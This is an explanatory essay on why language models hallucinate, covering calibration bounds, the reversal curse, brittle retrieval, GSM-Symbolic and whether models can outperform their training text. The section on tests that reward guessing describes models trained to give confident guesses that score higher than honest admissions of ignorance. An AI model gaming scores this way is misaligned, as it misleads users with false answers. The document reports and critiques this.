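False statements in the training data cannot explain the three invented birthdays. Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical account of such errors, and they assume that every training sentence is true.

The argument begins with an imaginary test of telling true statements from false ones. Half the statements are true and of the kind that appear in the training text, and the other half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can be turned into a classifier for this test. If there are F plausible false statements, the classifier accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/F, and otherwise rejects it.

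The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each has a cost when the model writes:

- If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/F and will sometimes write it.
- If it rejects a true statement, the model gives too little probability to something people really write. A well-trained model gives about the right total probability to the statements it accepts, so it must also give about the right total to those it rejects. True statements are few, and each rejected one gets at most 1/F, so most of that total goes to false statements.

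Adding the two costs together gives

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − T/F − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes something false, and T is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often accepted statements appear in the model's output and how often they appear in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If accepted statements made up 90% of the output but only 80% of the text, further training would lower their probabilities, because lowering them all slightly would reduce the loss.

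If someone never appears in the training text, a question about their birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so T/F is 2/364, or about 0.005. No classifier can do better than a coin toss here, so the misclassification rate is 0.5. The error rate is then at least 1 − 0.005 − δ, so a calibrated model that gives a date will almost always be wrong.

This assumes that people answer such questions with dates in the training text. If they often wrote "I don't know" when asked about a birthday, a calibrated model would generate that answer equally often. But a page about someone usually either gives their birthday or leaves it out.

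The remaining step is to estimate how many questions concern people the training text doesn't mention. Suppose a training text contains ten birthday statements: four about Ana, four about Ben, one about Carla and one about Dov. If one statement is removed at random, there is a two in ten chance that it was about Carla or Dov, and the nine left for training then don't mention that person. The share of statements whose subject appears only once therefore estimates the chance that the next question will be about someone missing from the training text. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

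With s as that share and N as the number of training statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/F − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Take an invented collection of 100 million birthday statements, all true. Eighty million are about well-known people and repeat the same dates many times. The other 20 million each give the birthday of a person who appears nowhere else, perhaps in an obituary. Here s is 0.2, and the bound is

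0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ = 0.18 − δ

A calibrated base model would therefore give a false date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this example, so the bound is fairly tight. With a million statements and the same s, the bound would drop to about 8%, because the √N term becomes much larger.

The errors the bound counts are about people who never appeared in the text, so it would hold even if a model perfectly remembered all 20 million birthdays it had seen once. Real models also fail to store many of the rarer facts they have read, as in the experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li. Their true error rate on obscure people could be well above the bound, though they rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong.

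Checking every one of the 100 million statements would not change the bound, and strict filtering could raise it. Suppose a filter discards half of all pages for reasons unrelated to birthdays. Of every 100 people whose birthdays were on two pages, about 50 would be left with one page and 25 with none. Such losses don't matter for famous people, whose birthdays are on thousands of pages. Developers concerned about rare facts therefore have a reason to want more web text, including pages that a quality classifier would reject.

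### Objections to the bound

The most important limit, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that the bound applies only to calibrated models. An uncalibrated system can avoid hallucinating. For example, a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it responded "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated, as it did with GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. So the bound explains why base models make things up, but it does not set a minimum hallucination rate for a finished chatbot or support the common claim that hallucination is inevitable.

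Birthdays also fit the proof unusually well, because it assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. A person's native language or profession is often easy to guess from the rest of a page, and a model that has learned such patterns will do better than the bound suggests. The proof also assumes that people ask about subjects in the same proportions as the text covers them. Users will see fewer errors if they mostly ask about celebrities and more if they ask about their neighbours.

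*Innovation* (2026) points out a further weakness in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the result by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. The 2023 theorem's error term grows with the number of training documents unless one assumes something about how probability is spread over the facts. Without that assumption, the error term for a very large training set can exceed the predicted hallucination rate, and then the theorem guarantees nothing. In the 2025 version's set-up, the error term shrinks as the text grows, but this relies on assuming that answers are random.

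The theory fits long answers less well than single facts. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains even one falsehood, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as a biography that is entirely wrong.

These objections show that the size of the effect depends on the kind of fact and on what happens after pretraining, but they don't show that dirty text is the main cause.

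### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to admit when they don't know something, and it has partly done so. It has also made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist anyway because of how developers test their models.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both answer 60 correctly. On the other 40, the first model answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets four right. The second model scores 64% and the first 60%, even though the second gave 36 false answers and the first gave none. Under this kind of scoring, guessing never scores lower than "I don't know", so a developer who trains for high scores will end up with a model that guesses.

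Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests, including SWE-bench for programming and the science exam GPQA. Nine marked each answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer that contained hallucinations. They argue that adding a few tests for hallucination would not change much as long as the tests that determine a model's ranking reward guessing.

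"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a confidence target to existing tests. The instructions would be to answer only if more than, say, 90% sure, because a wrong answer loses nine points, a right one earns one, and "I don't know" scores zero. At exactly 90% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so answering helps only above that level. Under these rules, the cautious model would score 60, and the bold one, with 64 right answers and 36 wrong, would score 64 − 36 × 9 = −260.

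This part of the paper is an argument about incentives. The survey of tests shows that guessing raises scores, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both kinds of scoring to measure the difference. Developers can also reward honesty in training even if public tests reward guessing. Still, this cause does not depend on web text. A model trained only on flawless encyclopaedias would learn to guess if its later training rewarded guesses.

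The same problem affects published hallucination rates. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions and gets ten wrong has an error rate of 10% across all the questions but 20% across those it answered. A model can also reach an error rate of zero by never answering. A useful comparison therefore needs each model's shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals on the same questions, along with whether the model could search the web.

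### What search tools change

Many chatbots can now look up rare facts before they answer instead of relying on what they learned in training. A model that finds the one obituary with a person's birthday only has to copy the date, regardless of how often, if ever, the obituary appeared in its training text. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations.

Search helps less with the other causes. It won't decrypt a message or count the letters in a word, though a model that reasons step by step or runs a small program can count them. If the search finds nothing, a model whose training rewarded guessing may still guess. Search can also reintroduce falsehoods when the model answers, because the page it finds may repeat the myth about knuckles. Lin and colleagues made this point in 2021, when they suggested combining models with search on condition that the models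 could avoid unreliable sources.

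## Why models know a fact in one form and miss it in another

A model can also fail on a fact that its training text stated correctly and often. Brittle knowledge is knowledge a model can use in one form but not when the wording, order or context changes. For example, a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother, but can't name her son when given her name, has learned a true fact that it can use in only one direction. A model with false knowledge gives the same wrong answer however the question is asked, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. Because the user may get a hallucination in both cases, it takes several versions of a question to tell them apart.

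### The reversal curse

Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether language models can do the same. They invented celebrities, so that no model could already know about them, and gave GPT-3 further training on short sentences about them. For 30 celebrities the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30 the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. These are the results for the largest GPT-3:

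| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. When asked about the film, the model gave Daphne Barrington's name no higher probability than a random name from the training sentences. The results followed the same pattern with smaller models and with a larger dataset. The researchers also included facts about other celebrities in both orders, hoping to teach the model that such facts are reversible, but this made no difference.

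They then asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When the researchers named the parent and asked for the child, GPT-4 succeeded on only 33% of those pairs, even with ten attempts per question. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know what GPT-4's training text contained and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

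Models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, but training on a fact does not store its reverse. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but does not directly make A more probable after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified network. After training on facts in one order, the block of parameters that would hold the reversed facts is still zero, so the right answer scores no higher than any wrong one.

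Changing the training method helps, as we would expect if the method is the cause. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal test for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept next-token prediction but used every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, with names left intact. Their models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same compute.

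A bigger crawl would not be enough. A few facts appear on the web constantly but most appear rarely, so the text will always state many facts in only one order.

These remedies may fix less than they seem to. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that reversal improved only when training made the model predict the name itself. Their measurements of the models' internal activity suggest that the models stored the two directions of a fact separately, so a model that passes the reversal test has learned two facts where a person would have learned one.

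### Facts that a model stores but cannot use

The order in which a fact is written is only one reason a model may fail to retrieve it. In a 2023 experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether models can use what they store, using the same kind of invented biographies as in their capacity study. They pretrained small models on biographies containing six facts about each of 100,000 people, then trained them on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models had never seen questions about the people in the second half, so they had to draw the answers from the biographies.

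| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order of facts | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

The model in the first row could recite the biographies almost perfectly. Neither more training nor using a model more than five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes over the text, improved the answers. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name.

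To find out why, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the training data had one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared, when its accuracy rose to 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta". A question that gives only the person's name leaves out those other details. When the training data had five varied biographies per person, the classifier could identify all six facts almost perfectly from the name alone.

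The model also became much better at answering questions about people with only one biography when the training text contained many different biographies of each person in a group of "celebrities". Including questions and answers in pretraining, instead of saving them for later, raised accuracy to 86.6% even with one biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers have small models rewrite rare but important text in several ways before pretraining.

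### What filters do to restatements

These results suggest that removing near-duplicates could do harm if it treats five accounts of one life as repetition. The method that Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb mostly keeps such accounts because it compares wording. For example, two of Allen-Zhu and Li's sample biographies give the same six facts about the same woman. One has 50 distinct five-word sequences and the other has 42, but they share only three, mostly around the name of her university. That is about 3% of all the sequences, and by the FineWeb formula, the chance that the program would treat them as duplicates is far less than one in a billion. The risk is greater for pages that only rearrange the same sentences, and for any restatement if a developer uses a tool that compares meaning instead of words.

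Quality filters are probably the greater danger. Suppose 20 pages mention a minor scientist's discovery, and a strict filter keeps one page in 14. That is roughly the share of English text that survives the DCLM-Baseline pipeline. If the filter discarded pages at random, one or two of the 20 would remain. The fact would still be in the dataset, perhaps in its best-written form, but the model might be unable to use it. Training on the filtered text for ten epochs would repeat the same wording ten times, and the first row of the table shows that kind of repetition failing.

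The reversal curse gives a similar reason to filter leniently. An encyclopaedia article about an actor names his mother, while a sentence that starts with the mother is more likely to come from a family-history site or a local newspaper. A classifier trained to recognize encyclopaedia articles could easily score those pages lower. Neither group of researchers tested web filters, so the size of the effect is unknown. The benefit that spread from the "celebrities" also suggests that a model doesn't need every fact in many forms.

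### GSM-Symbolic and the replies to it

A model's use of a method can be brittle too. Developers have long tested models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and models may have seen its questions in training. Partly for this reason, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates in *GSM-Symbolic* and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In a second test, they added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer.

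| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-trained) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's were smaller than average. He still has 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models were matching each question to similar ones in their training text and copying the steps, without real logical reasoning.

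The evidence from new names and numbers was never strong. The scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3 hardly changed, and a score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about three points. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new questions tended to contain larger numbers, and when the researchers accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and one trained for mathematics, they found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their result is not significant under the assumptions that some critics prefer. Długosz and colleagues did not repeat the test with irrelevant clauses, where the drops were far too large to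 be noise.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong forum post about a March 2026 replication, describes a different problem with that test. Apple had not released the questions, so the replication used 945 new clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. A second model, GPT-5.5, then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. A typical rejected clause stated that some of a player's baskets had later been reclassified as worth fewer points, which a sensible reader might take into account. On the 117 that passed, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

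This held even for the 2024 version of GPT-4o, so better models cannot be the whole explanation. Much of the original drop may have occurred because models treated a detail as relevant simply because it was included. However, GPT-5.5 may have correctly handled only the clauses that are easiest to dismiss. Ambiguity also does little to justify the kiwi answer, because small kiwis should still be counted.

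### Where models stand in late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent test of 544 simple questions, 58% of them with an image. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those in the same family need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

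The researchers, who work at Google, gave each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. To measure consistency, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, although it was right 91.2% of the time on a single try.

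The consistency score penalizes rare mistakes heavily. Suppose a model gets 23 of its 24 tries at a family of questions right. Its single-try accuracy is 96%, but the family scores only 33%, because four tries drawn from the six at the affected question avoid the mistake only a third of the time. A low score can therefore come from rare mistakes spread over many families. Such mistakes still matter to a company that wants to run a task thousands of times without checking the results.

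Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The largest causes were misjudged positions and miscounted objects. The nine best models were consistent on 83% to 97% of text-only families, so brittleness on simple written questions is now fairly uncommon in leading models, though it hasn't disappeared.

The test also overstates everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working without calculators correctly answered 90.8% of their questions, a lower score than the best models achieved. They had one try each at one question per family, so their consistency is unknown.

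### Pattern matching or missing data

Gary Marcus has long treated failures like these as evidence that language models do not understand what they write. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, he welcomed the Apple results and quoted one of the researchers, who attributed the models' behaviour to "sophisticated pattern matching". Someone who understands subtraction can apply it whatever the fruit is called and whatever else the question mentions. If a model's answer changes with such details, the argument goes, it must be relying on resemblance to examples and will fail on questions unlike them.

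Marcus returned to this in 2025 in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. Apple researchers had just reported that even models that reason step by step fail on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving discs between pegs. A Spanish team then repeated the key experiments and, according to the news site The Decoder, confirmed the sharp drop in performance on harder puzzles but disputed Apple's interpretation.

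One reply to Marcus is that language models do match patterns, but that saying so is not a criticism. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the meaningful words in sentences with nonsense. A model recovered "He dragged a spare chair" from "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". No training page could have contained the nonsense sentence, so the model had to work from grammar and context. If pattern matching can do that much, calling a model a pattern matcher does not show that it lacks understanding.

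The machine-learning researcher Leandro von Werra offers another explanation in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*. A jagged frontier is the uneven boundary between what models can and cannot do, and he thinks it follows the supply of training data. Models became good at programming because so much programming work is recorded publicly, with 28 million public repositories and more than a billion recorded changes a year. They improved at mathematics after developers collected or generated up to a trillion tokens of it. They lag in science because published papers leave out most of the process, such as failed experiments and arguments over how to interpret a measurement.

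Von Werra is nearly as sceptical as Marcus about what models do with their data, and sees "no notable signs of generalization". The nonsense sentences are evidence against that view, and so is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since no training text contained one. But he and Marcus disagree about the remedy. If gaps in the data cause the failures, developers can fill them one at a time, whereas Marcus's argument implies that new gaps will keep appearing.

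### Evidence that could separate the two views

If missing data is the problem, adding the missing text should fix a failure, and the fix should spread to similar cases that the new text doesn't cover. If models only match surface patterns, the fix should stay close to the new examples. The experiments point both ways:

- In Allen-Zhu and Li's study, varied biographies of some people made facts about other people usable, so the benefit spread.
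- In Berglund and colleagues' study, showing some facts in both orders did nothing for the rest.
- Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a small model on 10,000 problems with one extra condition. It improved slightly on new problems of that kind but got worse on problems with two.

With more recent models, researchers can also test the effect of reasoning longer without changing the training. On the mathematical and rule-following families in Humanity's First Exam, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was consistent 55.1% of the time at low reasoning effort and 97.5% at high effort. The training data was the same, so a gap in it cannot explain most of the low-effort failures. The result is also evidence against the idea that the model has no general procedure to apply. On vision, high effort raised the score only from 66.8% to 69.9%, which suggests a gap in either the training data or the way the model processes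 images.

A missing skill should also affect all four questions in a family, whether the cause is a lack of data or a lack of understanding. But Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others. Gemini 4 Carbon was consistent on 80.5% of families, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures had been unrelated to one another. Yet models from different companies often failed the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version and mostly got the other three right. Random slips would not produce that pattern, so some detail of the question must have been hard for nearly all of them.

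The result that best fits Marcus's account covers only 8% of wrong answers. In these, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, ignoring the detail the researchers had changed. A model that matched questions to familiar text would make this kind of mistake, and an abundance of text about the familiar puzzle probably makes the problem worse. Training on more altered riddles might fix it for riddles, but that would settle the dispute only if models then also noticed changed details in other kinds of questions.

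Neither explanation mainly blames low-quality web text. Von Werra comes closer, saying that good material on mathematics and programming was sparse on the web and that early training sets were "very raw", but he is mostly describing text that nobody had collected or written. Marcus's objection, like the one about stochastic parrots, does not depend on how good the text is. In the experiments on reversal and on unusable facts, every training sentence was grammatical and consistent with the others, so cleaning the text would have changed nothing. A critic could keep premise 2 by counting missing variety as a kind of poor quality, but the remedy would then be to state each fact in more ways, including some found on pages that strict filters throw away.

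## Whether a model can be more accurate than its text

Premise 3 of the argument from data quality is that a model trained to predict text cannot be better than that text. If this is true, errors in web text limit the model's accuracy no matter how much it is scaled.

### The case for a ceiling

As in the example of Canberra and Sydney, the pretraining loss is lowest for a model that repeats people's errors as often as people make them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Transcendence*. Suppose several people answer the same questions equally often, and a model learns to predict their answers perfectly. Its output is then an average of theirs, and so is its accuracy. If three people are right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time. It is more accurate than the worst of them, but it can't be more accurate than the best, because an average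 can't exceed the highest number in it.

However, the average depends on the prompt. A perfect predictor continues a careful page differently from a careless one, so a prompt that resembles careful writing should bring out better answers. In a March 2023 interview, Patel put the ceiling claim to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Sutskever replied that you could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight and wisdom would say, even if no such person exists. This goes further than the point about careful pages, because pretraining corrects a model's predictions only for writers in the training text. It doesn't check what the model predicts for a writer wiser than any of them.

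### Predicting what a writer only recorded

Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it, as Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what follows. Similarly, scientists can run an experiment and write down what happened, but a model has to work out the outcome itself to predict the results section of their paper.

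*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter post from 2026, gives a medical example that it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. In the example, doctors write case notes about a new disease that none of them understands. They record each patient's history and symptoms, and later whether the patient developed a fever.

To see why a model would learn more from these notes than the doctors did, suppose half the patients with a cough develop a fever, but the share is 90% among those who farm bats and 10% among the rest. A model that gives every patient a 50% chance of fever has an average loss of 0.69 on the word that records the outcome, while one that has learned the connection with bats has a loss of 0.33. Training therefore favours the connection even if no doctor noticed it, and the model can then forecast the next patient's fever better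 than any of them.

This works because the notes record what happened. If the doctors also wrote down a diagnosis and all mistook the disease for influenza, training would favour predicting "influenza". Much web text consists of opinions and second-hand claims, and for these the best prediction is whatever people tend to say.

Yudkowsky also argues that predicting exactly which mistake someone will make can take more understanding than making it. He compares the model to an actress playing a person less clever than she is. But a model capable of answering correctly might still give the popular wrong answer, as the larger versions of GPT-3 may have done on TruthfulQA.

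Several readers objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the models' training task is "harder than being an actual human". One pointed out that being human has no obvious maximum score either, since a cleverer person does better at it. In the comments, Yudkowsky confirmed a narrower reading, that the task is harder than performing at the level people actually reach, which is also true of chess and of calculating digits of pi. His argument shows that a model can still lower its loss by improving beyond human ability, so the training signal doesn't run out at that point. It doesn't show that a real model will improve that far. For instance, a model could lower its loss by factoring enormous numbers, but there is no reason to expect pretraining to produce a model that can do this.

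### When errors cancel

A model can also improve on its sources without understanding anything they missed. Take a question with two possible answers and 11 independent sources, each right 60% of the time. The chance that at least six of them are right is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

which comes to about 75%. Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k sources are right. With 101 sources the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

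A model that gave each answer as often as its sources do would still be right only 60% of the time. To benefit from the majority being right, it has to favour its most probable answer. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each token as often as the model's probabilities indicate. At a temperature of τ, it first raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 changes them to about 0.98 and 0.02. At temperatures close to zero, the program almost always picks the likelier answer.

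Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, where ratings make skill easy to measure. They took games played on Lichess, a chess site, from January to October 2023, and trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of the games one character at a time. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. They didn't give the models the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

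| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No improvement on the players |

At a temperature of 1, none of the models beat the players it had learned from, as the proof predicts. The first model's gain at low temperature is very large, because a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score over 90% against them.

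Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders. Different players blunder in different ways, so the model gives any one blunder a low probability.

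Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because the players in its training data were too alike. In their explanation, a player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in the 1500 dataset were less varied. But those positions came mostly from openings and endgames, so they give limited support to the explanation, which was proposed after the result was known.

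After about 15 moves almost every chess position is new, so the models must have generalized from similar positions rather than simply picking the most common recorded move. But Zhang and colleagues caution that cancelling out players' errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

When questions have more than two possible answers, a model can do well even with much less accurate sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented many facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who wrote about them. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had a wrong belief about each of the others. A language model trained on text from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many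 different wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model was right only about as often as a single expert.

### What specialists add

The proof that a perfect copy cannot beat its best source assumes that everyone writes equally often about everything. In practice, lawyers write more about law than other people do. Abreu and colleagues show that such differences in topic can be enough for a model to do better than any of its sources.

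In a hypothetical example, 100 authors write about five subjects, and 20 of them specialize in each. Every author is right 90% of the time in their own subject and 10% of the time in the others, where non-specialists all believe the same myths. Each author is therefore right 26% of the time across the five subjects. If everyone wrote equally often about every subject, 26% of the statements would be right too.

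Now suppose that the chance of an author writing about a fact is

αs + (1 − α)

where s is the author's accuracy in that subject and α measures how far authors keep to what they know. At α = 1, the specialists contribute 18 statements on a typical fact, of which 16.2 are right. The other 80 authors contribute eight statements, of which 0.8 are right. In total, 17 out of 26 statements are right, or 65%. A model that copied these proportions exactly would be right 65% of the time in every subject, although none of its authors is right more than 26% of the time. At low temperature it would do better still.

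This advantage is fragile. At α = 0.8, non-specialists write much more about what they don't know, and only 46% of the statements are right. A model that copied these statements would still be more accurate than any single author, but one that always gave the most common answer would now repeat the myth. In the experiments, accuracy likewise rose with α. Given enough experts, models were nearly perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. However, Abreu and colleagues appear to have drawn the experts' wrong beliefs at random, which is easier for a model to overcome than a myth everyone shares.

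A model might also combine facts that no single author held together. One expert may know where a woman works, and another may know which city the company is in. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on separate facts of this kind, along with 80,000 examples that combined two facts known to the same expert. They then asked questions that required facts from two different experts:

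| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing the commonest suitable answer | 20% |
| Answering directly | 34% |
| Answering directly, after training on more varied wording | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step first | Over 60% |

The model had learned the separate facts almost perfectly, so its errors came from failing to combine them. When it writes "she works at this company" before naming the city, it splits one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered. Models can therefore go beyond what any one author knew, but in this experiment they did so reliably only when they wrote out their reasoning. All the facts in the experiment were true, and Abreu and colleagues did not study the discovery of new skills.

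### Errors that many sources share

Web pages are rarely independent, because people copy from one another. Take the 11 sources again, each right 60% of the time, and let some of them repeat a single original while the rest remain independent:

| Sources repeating the same original | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 6 or more | 60% |

If six of the 11 pages are copies of one page, the vote depends on that page alone, and the majority is no more accurate than a single page. Popular misconceptions lower accuracy further. If each independent source is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, so favouring the most common answer makes the model less accurate than a typical source.

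In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on thousands of mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For some models, the wrong solutions contained random errors, while for others they applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type.

He then added up the probabilities that a model gave to every wrong solution his program could have generated, and compared the total with the probability of the correct one. A model that copied the proportions in its text would give the correct solution a probability of 50%. Simpler tests, which compare the correct solution with just one wrong one, make a model look better than it is, because the probability of being wrong is spread over many answers.

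When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution. When they followed a consistent false rule, it assigned 48.8%, slightly below half because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. For models with up to 3 billion parameters, the figures were about 55% to 57% with random errors and about 50% with a consistent rule. Larger models were no better at favoring the correct solution over one that followed the false rule. Models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed that rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

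Krestnikov repeated the comparison on Wikipedia paragraphs in which he had replaced every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text did not prefer the originals. The altered paragraphs were as consistent as the originals, so nothing in the text showed which version was true.

A model that copied its text perfectly would score 50%, not 59%. Real models copy imperfectly, and here the errors slightly favoured the truth. Nobody has established why. Krestnikov originally proposed that correct mathematics takes less information to store than a collection of random mistakes, but withdrew the claim after two of his own tests failed to support it. He also couldn't explain why the models shifted some probability to the truth from one false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in each solution. Models with fewer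 than 86 million parameters showed no preference for correct solutions in the main experiment, perhaps because they spread too much probability over solutions that never appeared in the text.

Typos and arithmetic slips are closer to random errors, while conspiracy theories and popular health myths are closer to consistent ones, because thousands of pages repeat the same claim and support it with related claims.

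### Learning which sources to trust

A person can reject a common myth by trusting a medical textbook over a social media post. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can learn something similar without instruction. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

In the first stage, the training text gave famous people meaningless aliases. A definition might identify "xyz" as Cleopatra, while separate questions and answers described xyz as a queen. Each definition started with one of two random strings of letters, each representing a source. Definitions from the first source always agreed with the questions and answers, while those from the second never did. For example, if the second source identified "abc" as Socrates, the answers about abc described someone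 else.

The second stage introduced new aliases and gave only their definitions, again labelled with the two strings. When the researchers then asked about these aliases, the model answered better if the definition had come from the first source, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the two sources differently. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from each source. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learns how to learn without training designed for that purpose.

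The effect was small but statistically clear. It became noticeable in models with one billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. That is encouraging for scaling, although larger models also know more about the people in the questions. Contrary to the simple account, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions from a third source it had never seen before than with those from the reliable one. The researchers have no explanation for this. They also used only artificial data.

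In another version of the experiment, the first source was right 95% of the time and the second was wrong 95% of the time. The source of a definition then influenced the model more than whether that definition fitted the questions. The model absorbed the reliable source's errors more than the unreliable source's correct definitions. A model that learned to rely on an encyclopaedia in this way would probably learn the encyclopaedia's mistakes too.

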